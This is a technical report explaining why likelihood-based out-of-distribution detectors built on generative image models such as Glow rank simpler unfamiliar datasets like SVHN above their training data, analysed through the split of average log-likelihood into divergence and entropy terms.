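# The entropy problem in likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection

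## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar data, and how it fails

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. It matters because most systems cannot reject an input. A classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, and it can be confidently wrong. Louizos and Welling showed in 2017 that rotating a handwritten digit can make a neural network classify it as a different digit with high confidence. A detector could hold such inputs back for a person to check.

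The training data come from a distribution P. The detector should accept inputs from P, which are in-distribution, and flag inputs from any other distribution Q, which are out-of-distribution. One could train a classifier on examples of both kinds, but Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, that its success depends on how closely those examples resemble the unfamiliar data that later turn up. Usually nobody knows in advance what those data will be.

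A generative model seems to offer a way to detect inputs from an unfamiliar distribution Q without any examples from Q. The model is a probability distribution P_θ, with density p_θ, fitted only to samples from the familiar distribution P. It gives every possible input x a score, the log-likelihood log p_θ(x). Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, state the usual rule: fix a threshold τ using in-distribution data, and flag any input that scores below it. If τ is the fifth percentile of the scores of held-out familiar data, the detector wrongly flags about 5% of familiar inputs. Christopher Bishop proposed the idea in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), who tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, report that a panel at a 2017 workshop on approximate Bayesian inference was still suggesting it.

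The rule assumes that training raises the density around the training data and, because a density must integrate to one, should leave little for inputs that look nothing like the training set. But this constraint applies to probability, which is density multiplied by volume, whereas the score is the density at a single point. A region can therefore score very highly even if the model would almost never produce a sample there. For example, a density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth of a unit long holds a probability of only 0.001.

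### Models that supply a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that turns an input x into a vector z of the same length. The designer fixes a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian, and the density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p_θ(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term accounts for stretching. If f stretches one coordinate by a factor of two, the term adds log 2, because an interval in x then maps to an interval twice as long in z and has the probability of that longer interval. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) is a flow of this kind for images. Many of its layers leave half of their input unchanged and use that half to compute the scale and shift for the other half, so the inverse and the determinant take little computation.

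Autoregressive models predict each value of an input from the values before it in a fixed order, so p_θ(x) is the product of the conditional probabilities p_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}). PixelCNN does this pixel by pixel and, like a flow, computes the likelihood exactly.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) first draws a hidden vector z and then generates x from z by means of a neural network, the decoder. The likelihood of x is an integral over every z that could have produced it, and nobody can compute that integral for a realistic network. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies an approximate distribution q(z|x) over the hidden vectors behind x, and training maximises a lower bound:

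log p_θ(x) ≥ average over q(z|x) of log p_θ(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where p(z) is the fixed distribution of hidden vectors and KL is a measure of mismatch defined below. Duarte and colleagues warn that the gap between the bound and the true value may be large. A strange score from a VAE could thus be an artefact of the bound, an excuse that flows and autoregressive models do not have.

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a flexible continuous density can put ever narrower spikes on those 256 levels, driving the log-likelihood towards infinity without capturing anything about images. Adding random noise as wide as the gap between adjacent levels prevents this by spreading each level over a small cell. Kim and Yoon, who scale pixels to run from 0 to 1, draw the noise uniformly between 0 and 1/256. With cells of width one, the average log-density over a cell is a lower bound on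 the log of the probability that the model assigns to the cell, so the score again means something close to a probability. Nalisnick and colleagues trained all their models with input noise.

### Units and definitions

Two coins are enough to fix the vocabulary: a fair one, and a biased one that lands heads nine times in ten.

The entropy H[Q] is the average of −log q(x) over data from Q. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (0.693 nats) per flip. The biased coin's entropy is lower, at 0.469 bits (0.325 nats), because its flips are easier to guess. For continuous data, entropy can be negative, because a density can exceed one, which makes −log q(x) negative. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of length one half has density 2 throughout the interval and an entropy of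 −1 bit.

The cross-entropy is the average of −log p_θ(x) over data from Q, which is the average score with its sign changed. Suppose the data are flips of the fair coin and the model is the biased one. Then −log p_θ(x) is 0.152 bits for heads and 3.322 bits for tails, and the average is 1.737 bits. Of this, 1 bit is the fair coin's entropy, and the remaining 0.737 bits are the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P_θ), which is the average of log q(x) − log p_θ(x) over Q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P_θ are the same. For the training distribution P, the divergence KL(P‖P_θ) is the model error. Because the entropy H[P] does not depend on the model, maximising the average log-likelihood of the training data amounts to minimising the model error.

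Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, the cross-entropy in bits divided by the number of input values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Ten flips of a fair coin carry 10 bits, or 1 bit per dimension. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a model that gives equal probability to all 256 levels of each value would assign every image 8 bits per dimension.

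Evaluating a detector requires a measure that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random out-of-distribution one. If two in-distribution inputs score 3 and 1 and two out-of-distribution inputs score 2 and 0, the in-distribution input has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score out-of-distribution inputs higher, which this report calls likelihood reversal.

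### The reversal experiment

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on one image collection and scored the test images of another with the same dimensions. They trained one model on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object such as dogs and trucks, and used it to score SVHN, house numbers cropped from street photographs. They trained another on FashionMNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, and used it to score the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their networks were smaller than the original Glow to fit on one graphics processor, but still performed reasonably well, reaching 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35 for the original.

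| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.262 |

In both pairs, the unfamiliar images have a higher average log-likelihood than the familiar ones, by more than one bit per dimension. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-sized image, the gap of 1.075 adds up to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, in favour of house numbers that were not in the training data. The histograms show the whole body of SVHN scores shifted upwards, so a few outliers do not explain the average.

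The same thing happened with Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and tested on SVHN. With Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, SVHN scored far higher than the training data, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scored modestly higher. PixelCNN and a VAE also reversed the ranking on both original pairs, so neither the VAE's bound nor a peculiarity of flows can fully explain the failure. In Glow, the stretching term lifted SVHN above CIFAR-10, but a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input still reversed the ranking. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the likelihood curves for the two datasets never crossed. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left the gap nearly unchanged.

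The rule works in the other direction. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Likelihood therefore does separate the datasets, but whether this helps detection depends on which one the model was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues used a second-order approximation to link the asymmetry to SVHN's smaller pixel variance. They also found that an image of a single grey level received a higher likelihood than any other input they tried.

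Later and stronger models still have the problem. Kim and Yoon tested ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested a continuous flow, which carries noise to data along a learned velocity field. They trained it by flow matching, a current method that fits this field directly. The plain log-likelihood had the following AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested against | Kim and Yoon, ResFlow | Bomatter and colleagues, flow matching |
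|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |

A figure of 0.026 is far below chance. Flagging high scores instead of low ones would separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN almost perfectly, but this inverted rule would fail just as badly for a model trained on SVHN. One of the original reversals disappeared in Kim and Yoon's tests, where ResFlow trained on FashionMNIST reached 0.880 against MNIST. They had enlarged the images and copied the grey channel three times, so the architecture may not be the reason, but the result shows that the pair of data sets does not determine the outcome by itself.

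Many researchers have stopped relying on raw likelihood. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, call likelihood the most direct way to detect unfamiliar data with a generative model, but they cite the reversal and turn to other signals from diffusion models. These models generate data by removing noise step by step, and the usual substitute for likelihood in them is reconstruction error, which measures how badly the model restores an input after noise has corrupted it. The analysis in *DUO* shows that this score can also reverse when the unfamiliar inputs are easy enough to denoise.

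The high-scoring images tend to be simple. Bomatter and colleagues found the highest likelihoods on plain images with constant backgrounds, and the pattern also appears within a single data set. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and compared that ranking with the images' order by JPEG file size, smallest first. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN, and 0.76 for a diffusion model. They then trained Glow on a single image, the most complex in the training set by the model's own density. It still ordered the test images much as the full model did, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 at two points in training. For PixelCNN++ trained on a single image, the correlation was only 0.13, so the effect varies by architecture.

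Lu and colleagues regard the reason simpler data score higher as an open problem, at least in this general form. Maximum-likelihood training does not explicitly favor simple images, and when a model is trained on images of dogs and trucks, giving house numbers a high score does nothing to improve the training objective.

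## Splitting the average log-likelihood into divergence and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offered a short algebraic explanation for the high scores of simple unfamiliar data. The average score over a set of data is the sum of two terms. One depends on how badly the model fits the data, and the other depends only on how random the data are. Unfamiliar data that are much less random than the training data can therefore score higher on average, even when the model is perfect.

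### Deriving the identity

Let E_Q[·] stand for the average over inputs drawn from Q, and let q be the density of Q. Adding and subtracting log q(x) inside the average leaves it unchanged:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = E_Q[log p_θ(x) − log q(x) + log q(x)]

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −E_Q[log q(x) − log p_θ(x)] + E_Q[log q(x)]

The first average on the right is the divergence KL(Q‖P_θ), and the second is the entropy H[Q] with its sign changed. Therefore

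E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H[Q]

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem assume that all the distributions have densities (or probabilities, for discrete data) and that Q has the same support as P, so the same inputs are possible under both. The split holds under the slightly weaker condition that both terms are finite, which requires the model to give positive density wherever Q puts data. If P and Q had disjoint supports and the model matched P exactly, the divergence would be infinite.

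For discrete data, the identity can be read in terms of code lengths. An ideal code built for the model uses −log₂ p_θ(x) bits to encode the input x. The entropy is the average length of the best possible code for Q, and the divergence is the extra average length from using the model's code instead. Very predictable data can take few bits to encode even with the wrong code.

The biased coin of the previous section, which lands heads nine times in ten, shows the effect. Suppose the model assigns heads its true probability of 0.9, and someone replaces the coin with one that has heads on both sides. Under the model, the original coin has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.469 bits per flip, all of it entropy. The double-headed coin has no entropy, and its average is 0.152 bits, all of it divergence. Its average log-likelihood is therefore 0.317 bits per flip higher than that of the coin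 the model was built for. A run of 100 heads is the most likely sequence of 100 flips under the model, although the original coin would produce it only about once in 38,000 attempts.

### The condition for reversal

The same identity holds with P in place of Q. Subtracting one from the other gives the form in which Kim and Yoon use it:

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H[Q] − H[P]

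A detector that rejects low scores needs the left side to be positive. The average scores are reversed exactly when it is negative, which means when

H[P] − H[Q] > KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ)

The left side is the entropy gap, and the right side is how much worse the model fits the unfamiliar data than the familiar data. Reversal happens on average when the entropy gap exceeds the difference in fit.

If the model is perfect, KL(P‖P_θ) is zero and the right side reduces to KL(Q‖P), which is never negative. A perfect model can therefore reverse the averages only for data with less entropy than the training data. If an imperfect model fits Q better than it fits P, the right side is negative, and the averages can reverse even without an entropy gap. So when a trained network reverses the order of two datasets, the reversal alone is not enough to identify which of the two causes is responsible.

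The condition would also explain why each reversal in the original experiments appears in only one direction. If Q has lower entropy than P, a perfect model trained on Q instead of P gives data from Q a higher average log-likelihood than data from P, by KL(P‖Q) + H[P] − H[Q]. Both the divergence and the entropy gap are positive here, so the detector works on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 is far more complex than SVHN, and FashionMNIST far more complex than MNIST, so the more complex dataset of each pair ostensibly has the higher entropy.

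### Why training leaves the entropy term alone

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem called this decomposition well known in 2021, and a version of it had already appeared in the paper by Nalisnick and colleagues that reported the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues used it only to explain training. H[P] does not contain θ, so its gradient with respect to the network's weights is zero and it has no effect on gradient descent. They therefore describe H[P] as a fixed constant and turn to the divergence.

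Dropping the entropy term is also harmless when researchers compare two models on the same test set. Both scores contain the same H[P], which cancels, so the difference in bits per dimension is the difference in fit. Detection instead compares one model's scores on different data, so the entropies no longer cancel. Glow's 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.389 on SVHN are each the sum of an entropy and a divergence, and neither figure alone shows how large the two parts are. Training also does not directly control KL(Q‖P_θ), because the objective contains no samples from Q.

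Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem applied the identity to both datasets and interpreted the result in terms of detection, which they had not seen anyone do before. They argue that high entropy lowers a dataset's likelihood, so even a perfect model could be unable to detect simpler data. They ran no experiments, and their empirical support is that the argument agrees with the pattern Nalisnick and colleagues had found, including the very high scores of constant images. They hoped to compare the sizes of the two terms later, but this requires estimating entropy in high dimensions, which is hard. Their argument shows that entropy can cause a reversal, but they did not measure the quantities needed to determine whether it caused the reversals seen in experiments.

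*Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the divergence term further for variational autoencoders (VAEs). Averaging the encoder's output over a dataset gives a distribution q(z) of hidden vectors, while the model itself draws hidden vectors from a fixed distribution p(z). The average score then equals −KL(q(z)‖p(z)), minus the entropy of the data, minus a correction that Li and colleagues attribute to imperfect training and limited capacity. Ideally, q(z) would differ greatly from p(z) for unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues argue that p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, is so broad that it can also cover the hidden vectors of such data. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden vectors of a model trained on FashionMNIST, the MNIST digits lay well apart from the clothing but were much harder to distinguish from random draws from p(z). A VAE can therefore have a small divergence term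 as well as an unfavourable entropy term. Li and colleagues still regard the ultimate reason for the reversal as unresolved.

### A perfect model that ranks the wrong data higher

We can test the claim on Gaussian data because we can write down a perfect model of them, which we can't do for real images. Let P be the standard Gaussian N(0, I) in n = 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let the model be P itself, so the model error is zero. Let Q be N(0, 0.25 I), which has the same mean as P but half the standard deviation in every coordinate.

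For a Gaussian with variance v in each of n independent coordinates, the two terms are

H = (n/2) log(2πe v)

KL from N(0, I) = (n/2)(v − 1 − log v)

Putting in v = 1 for P and v = 0.25 for Q gives the following values, in nats.

| | Familiar data, v = 1 | Unfamiliar data, v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4,359 | 2,230 |
| Divergence from the model | 0 | 977 |
| Average log-likelihood | −4,359 | −3,207 |

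The entropy gap is 2,129 nats. The divergence offsets 977 nats of this gap, so the unfamiliar data still have a higher average log-likelihood, by 1,152 nats or 0.54 bits per dimension. That is about half of SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 under Glow.

The same result follows without the decomposition. The model's log-density is −(n/2) log 2π − |x|²/2, so an input's score depends only on its distance from the origin, and closer inputs score higher. The average of |x|² is 3,072 for P and 768 for Q, so the average log-likelihood is higher for Q by half the difference, which is 1,152.

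In high dimensions, almost all of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell. Vectors from P have lengths close to 55.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and vectors from Q have lengths close to 27.7, so length alone separates them with essentially no error. The perfect model would essentially never generate a vector as short as those from Q, yet its density is higher there. Its density is highest at the origin, where there is almost no chance of finding a sample. If the data were images centred on mid-grey, the origin would be a uniform grey picture.

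Reversing the roles shows the asymmetry. With a perfect model of the narrow distribution, the broad data have a divergence of 2,479 nats and the entropy gap adds 2,129, so the narrow data's average log-likelihood is 4,608 nats higher.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by SVHN's smaller pixel variance. Their second-order formula multiplies half the curvature of the log-density by the difference in variance and sums over coordinates. It is exact in this example because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic, and it also gives 1,152 nats. The variance and entropy explanations agree here, but they differ when the unfamiliar data are simpler in some way other than having smaller pixel variance.

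Suppose Q keeps the full variance of P in every coordinate, but its coordinates come in 1,536 pairs with a correlation of 0.9. Each member of a pair now strongly predicts the other, so the entropy is 1,275 nats lower than that of P. The average of |x|² is still 3,072, so the average score is exactly the same as for P. The divergence has risen by 1,275 nats, which cancels the drop in entropy. Low entropy therefore does not by itself raise a score. The score of an input depends only on the model and the input, and q enters the decomposition only because the derivation added and subtracted it. The reversal requires data that have low entropy and also lie where the model's density is high, and the divergence term has to measure the second condition.

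Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scoring them with Glow. They left the familiar images unchanged. The AUROC rose steadily with the amount of noise and approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or roughly two and a half grey levels. Kim and Yoon also proved a lower bound on how far the average log-likelihood of the familiar data exceeds that of the noisy data, and this bound increases with the noise. For the divergence KL(Q‖P_θ), the bound uses only the fact that it cannot be negative, because nobody can control it without knowing Q.

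The experiment shows that a small change can undo the reversal, but adding noise changes the divergence as well as the entropy. In the Gaussian example, adding noise of variance 0.75 to Q turns it into P, so the entropy rises to 4,359 nats and the divergence falls to zero. With Glow, the noise could just as well increase the divergence, because a model of clean photographs may fit noisy images of house numbers badly. The entropy explanation predicts the rise in AUROC, but the experiment does not measure how much of that rise came from entropy.

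### From averages to single inputs

A detector scores one input at a time, and a higher average does not guarantee that most inputs score higher. For example, all familiar inputs could receive the same score, while 99% of unfamiliar inputs score 5 nats below it and 1% score 1,000 nats above it. The unfamiliar average would then be about 5 nats higher, even though the detector would correctly give the familiar input the higher score in 99% of familiar-unfamiliar pairs.

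Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem closed this gap in a later version of the paper, in a subsection that the workshop version does not contain. Draw X from P and Y from Q independently, and let Z = log p_θ(Y) − log p_θ(X). A pair is reversed when Z is positive. The mean of Z is

μ = KL(P‖P_θ) + H[P] − KL(Q‖P_θ) − H[Q]

and its variance σ² is the sum of the variances of the two scores, which must be finite. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity strays from its mean: the probability of a deviation of at least k standard deviations is at most 1/k². If μ is positive, Z can be zero or negative only by falling at least μ below its mean, which is μ/σ standard deviations. Setting k = μ/σ gives

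probability of reversal ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

For the Gaussian example, the score varies only through |x|²/2. *Optimal Concentration of Information Content for Log-Concave Densities* (Fradelizi, Madiman and Wang, 2015) gives the variance of |x|² for a standard Gaussian as 2n, so the variance of a familiar score is n/2, or 1,536. For Q, every |x|² is a quarter as large, so the variance is a sixteenth as large, or 96. The two variances add up to σ² = 1,632, so σ is about 40 nats, compared with a mean of 1,152. The bound is 1 − 1,632/1,152², so at least 99.8% of pairs are reversed.

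*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) uses the same pairwise reading of AUROC. Apart from ties, AUROC is one minus the probability of reversal, so in the example it is at most 0.0013. The usual threshold rule also fails. With the threshold at the fifth percentile of the familiar scores, about −4,424, the detector would flag 5% of the familiar inputs and practically none of the unfamiliar ones, whose scores cluster around −3,207 with a standard deviation of 10.

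### When the bound is strong and when it is empty

In the Gaussian example, each coordinate adds 0.375 nats to μ and 0.531 to the variance σ², so μ grows in proportion to the dimension n, while σ grows only with the square root of n. The ratio σ²/μ² is therefore 3.78/n. We can also compute the true probability of reversal for this example and compare it with the bound.

| Dimension | μ | σ | Chebyshev bound | True probability of reversal |
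|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.73 | none | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.03 | none | 0.800 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 0.056 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.06 | 0.528 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 7.29 | 0.962 | above 0.9999 |
| 3,072 | 1,152 | 40.4 | 0.9988 | above 0.9999 |

The bound is uninformative whenever σ is at least as large as μ, because it then guarantees only that a probability is at least zero or some negative number. This is the case in one dimension, even though seven in ten pairs are reversed. It is also the case in the invented example with 1% extreme scores, where σ is about 100, μ is about 5, and only one pair in a hundred is reversed. An uninformative bound is therefore not evidence of whether reversals are common or rare.

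The table also shows that dimension does not create the reversal in this example. The unfamiliar data has a small likelihood advantage in each coordinate, and adding coordinates makes that advantage more consistent. Kim and colleagues give two reasons why likelihood rarely fails on tabular data: it has fewer dimensions, and its features are less strongly correlated. They tested 47 datasets, most of a collection whose datasets typically have fewer than 100 features, and counted a failure only when likelihood did clearly worse than most other detectors. In low-dimensional data, an entropy gap has fewer coordinates over which to accumulate, but it can still favor the unfamiliar data.

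The square-root growth of σ needs more justification than the growth of μ. In the example, the log-density is a sum of independent contributions, whose deviations from their averages partly cancel. Bobkov and Madiman (2011), in *Concentration of the Information in Data with Log-Concave Distributions*, proved a similar result without independence for log-concave densities, meaning densities whose logarithm is concave, such as a Gaussian. The log-density of a random sample is then typically within order √n of its average, and the probability of a much larger deviation is exponentially small. Fradelizi and colleagues sharpened the result by showing that the variance is at most n and that no smaller limit holds for all log-concave densities. For a log-concave density in 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 55 nats.

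These theorems concern data scored by their own density, so they cover the familiar half of Z when the model is perfect, but they don't limit the model's scores on Q. The distribution of natural images is also unlikely to be log-concave. If it were, the pixel-by-pixel average of a dog photograph and a truck photograph would have a log-density at least as high as the average of the two photographs' log-densities, yet such blended images are rare in photograph collections. Bobkov and Madiman note that in general there is no reason to expect the log-density to concentrate.

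Concentration can fail when the familiar inputs come from a mixture. If half come from the broad Gaussian in the example and half from the narrow one, a perfect model's scores form two clusters 2,129 nats apart, with an overall standard deviation of about 1,065. The standard deviation grows in proportion to n, as fast as the gap between datasets could, so a higher dimension no longer tightens the Chebyshev bound.

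Published figures suggest that real images are closer to the mixture. Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, so about 93.6% of pairs are reversed. Chebyshev's lower bound on that share cannot exceed the true value, so σ must be at least a quarter of μ. If the average gap was near the 2,290 nats that Nalisnick and colleagues found, σ was at least 580 nats, about fourteen times its value in the Gaussian example. This estimate is rough because the AUROC and the gap come from separately trained networks. Still, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem were right to be cautious. They argue only that σ²/μ² can be small, and that failure on most single inputs follows when the average gap is large and the scores do not vary too widely.

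Nothing in the training objective keeps the variation down. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had made this point with a related inequality for familiar data. The probability that −log p_θ(x) differs from H[P] by more than ε, for a single x from P, is at most

(KL(P‖P_θ)² + variance of log p_θ(x) under P) / ε²

Maximum likelihood training reduces the divergence but does not affect the entropy. A model with a very small divergence can therefore still assign widely different log-likelihoods to in-distribution inputs, because some are more complex than others.

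Lu and colleagues regard this variation inside a dataset as more basic than the reversal between datasets, which they see as its most visible case. The identity cannot be used to rank two individual images, because a single image has no entropy, but it does apply to groups of images. We can split the training distribution P into a simple half and a complex half, and treat each half as Q. Each Q has twice the density of P inside its own half, so for a perfect model both halves have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Because the divergences are equal, the simple half has a higher average log-likelihood than the complex half by exactly the difference in their entropies.

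The same argument does not apply to the networks that Lu and colleagues trained on a single image. Such a network is a very poor model of the other images, so its divergence from each half could be very large, and the identity does not determine which divergence is larger. Glow still ranked the simple images first, which must be due to the network and how it extends its density to unseen images.

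## How large the entropy and divergence terms are on image data

The entropy of a real image collection is very hard to measure, so we can't look up how Glow's scores divide into entropy and divergence. But published averages limit the possible values. The bounds and other calculations below that combine these averages are this report's own unless credited to someone else.

### Bounds from the models' own scores

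A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy of any model on Q is at least H[Q]. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (2024) uses this fact to estimate the entropy of noisy images. It fits a model by maximum likelihood and takes the final loss as an upper bound on the entropy.

Glow trained on SVHN reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 has a cross-entropy of 2.389 on the same images. The divergence is whatever remains after subtracting the entropy, so

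KL(SVHN‖CIFAR-10 Glow) ≥ 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 bits per dimension

or about 1,020 bits per image. The same subtraction works for the greyscale pair. Glow trained on MNIST reaches 1.262 and Glow trained on FashionMNIST reaches 1.833 on the same digits, so the divergence is at least 0.571 bits per dimension, or 448 bits for an image of 784 pixels. The divergence term is therefore working in the right direction and is not small. It lowers the average score of house numbers by at least 1,020 bits, and they still come out ahead.

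The entropy gap has a similar bound. The entropy of CIFAR-10 is 3.464 minus Glow's model error on CIFAR-10, and the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057. Therefore

H[CIFAR-10] − H[SVHN] ≥ 1.407 − KL(CIFAR-10‖CIFAR-10 Glow)

For FashionMNIST and MNIST, the entropy gap is at least 1.696 bits per dimension minus Glow's error on FashionMNIST. These bounds would show that the entropy gap is large if Glow were a perfect model of its training data, but it is far from perfect.

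### Why the split remains unknown

*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model and describes this result as competitive with the best. The method computes an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so 2.50 is also an upper bound on the entropy. Glow gets 3.464 on CIFAR-10, so its error is at least 3.464 − 2.50 = 0.964 bits per dimension, or about 2,960 bits per image. Little of this error is overfitting, since Glow does only 0.078 bits per dimension better on its training images than on its test images.

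An error of 0.964 would leave a guaranteed entropy gap of 0.443 bits per dimension. But 0.964 is only the smallest error consistent with the result of Shen and colleagues, and the true error could be larger. Once it reaches 1.407, the bound guarantees nothing. The published figures are compatible with very different explanations of the reversal, as two invented cases show (in bits per dimension):

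| | Large entropy gap | No entropy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of CIFAR-10 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Entropy of SVHN | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Glow's error on CIFAR-10 | 0.964 | 1.964 |
| Divergence of SVHN from Glow | 1.389 | 0.889 |
| Average lead of SVHN over CIFAR-10 | 1.075 | 1.075 |

In the first case, Glow fits SVHN worse than CIFAR-10, as expected of a model trained on CIFAR-10, but SVHN still scores higher because the entropy gap is larger than the difference in fit. In the second case, the two datasets have the same entropy, and SVHN scores higher only because Glow fits it better than CIFAR-10. Both cases are consistent with all of Glow's average log-likelihoods.

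The first kind of case seems more likely. For the entropy gap to be zero, Glow's divergence from its training distribution would have to be 1.407 bits per dimension larger when trained on CIFAR-10 than when trained on SVHN. That is over 4,300 bits per image between networks of the same design. Some difference is expected because CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset, but this one would be very large. This is still only a plausibility argument, and the split between entropy and divergence can't be identified without a useful lower bound on the entropy of CIFAR-10.

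A lower bound on the entropy is hard to get from samples. A distribution that picks uniformly among one trillion distinct photographs has an entropy of only 40 bits per image, or 0.013 bits per dimension. Yet a training set of 50,000 draws from it would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of containing a repeated photograph, so a training set without repeats would not rule out this distribution. Concluding that the true entropy is higher requires some assumption about images.

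We could base the assumption on sensor noise. If we know how much independent noise the camera adds to each pixel, we can calculate the entropy of that noise pixel by pixel, and the noisy images must have at least that much entropy. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* treats this part of the entropy separately because the noise distribution factors over pixels, while the distribution of the images does not. The images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN come from many cameras and have been resized, so no simple noise model fits them.

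### Images of known entropy

For two artificial test sets, we know the entropy and can calculate the split. Nalisnick and colleagues scored an image whose pixels all have the value 128, and images of random pixels, with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. A set containing only one image has an entropy of zero. If "random" means that every value is drawn uniformly from the 256 levels, the random images have an entropy of 8 bits per dimension. The ranges for the two real datasets follow from the bounds above and from the fact that whole-number pixels cannot have negative entropy. (Adding uniform noise one level wide, the usual choice, leaves that entropy unchanged.)

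| Images scored by CIFAR-10 Glow | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant grey | 0.589 | 0 | 0.589 |
| SVHN | 2.389 | 0 to 2.057 | 0.332 to 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 0 to 2.50 | 0.964 to 3.464 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8 | 7.773 |

The constant grey image is the clearest case of the entropy problem. The model uses 1,809 bits to encode it, all of them wasted, because a set with one member needs no code. But the average CIFAR-10 photograph takes 10,641 bits, so the grey image still gets a much higher likelihood. Similarly, Glow trained on FashionMNIST gives an all-black image 0.339 bits per dimension.

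The divergence for random images depends heavily on the model. Under the FashionMNIST model, the images have an average negative log-likelihood of 8.686 bits per dimension, of which 8 bits are entropy and 0.686 are divergence. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the divergence is 7.773 bits per dimension. The entropy is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference of about 7 bits per dimension between the scores.

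### Smaller pixel variance

To derive the second-order formula behind their variance explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues expand log p_θ(x) around a point x₀, average the result over Q and over P, and subtract. The constant terms cancel. If both datasets have the same mean and x₀ is that mean, the first-order term vanishes as well, leaving

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] − E_P[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p_θ(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)}

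where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the pixels and ∇² log p_θ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the log-density curves. If the log-density curves downwards around the mean, data that stay closer to the mean get a higher average score.

The assumption of equal means is only roughly true. Every pixel mean in SVHN falls within the range of the CIFAR-10 means, but the two datasets' means differ by up to 38 grey levels at the same position.

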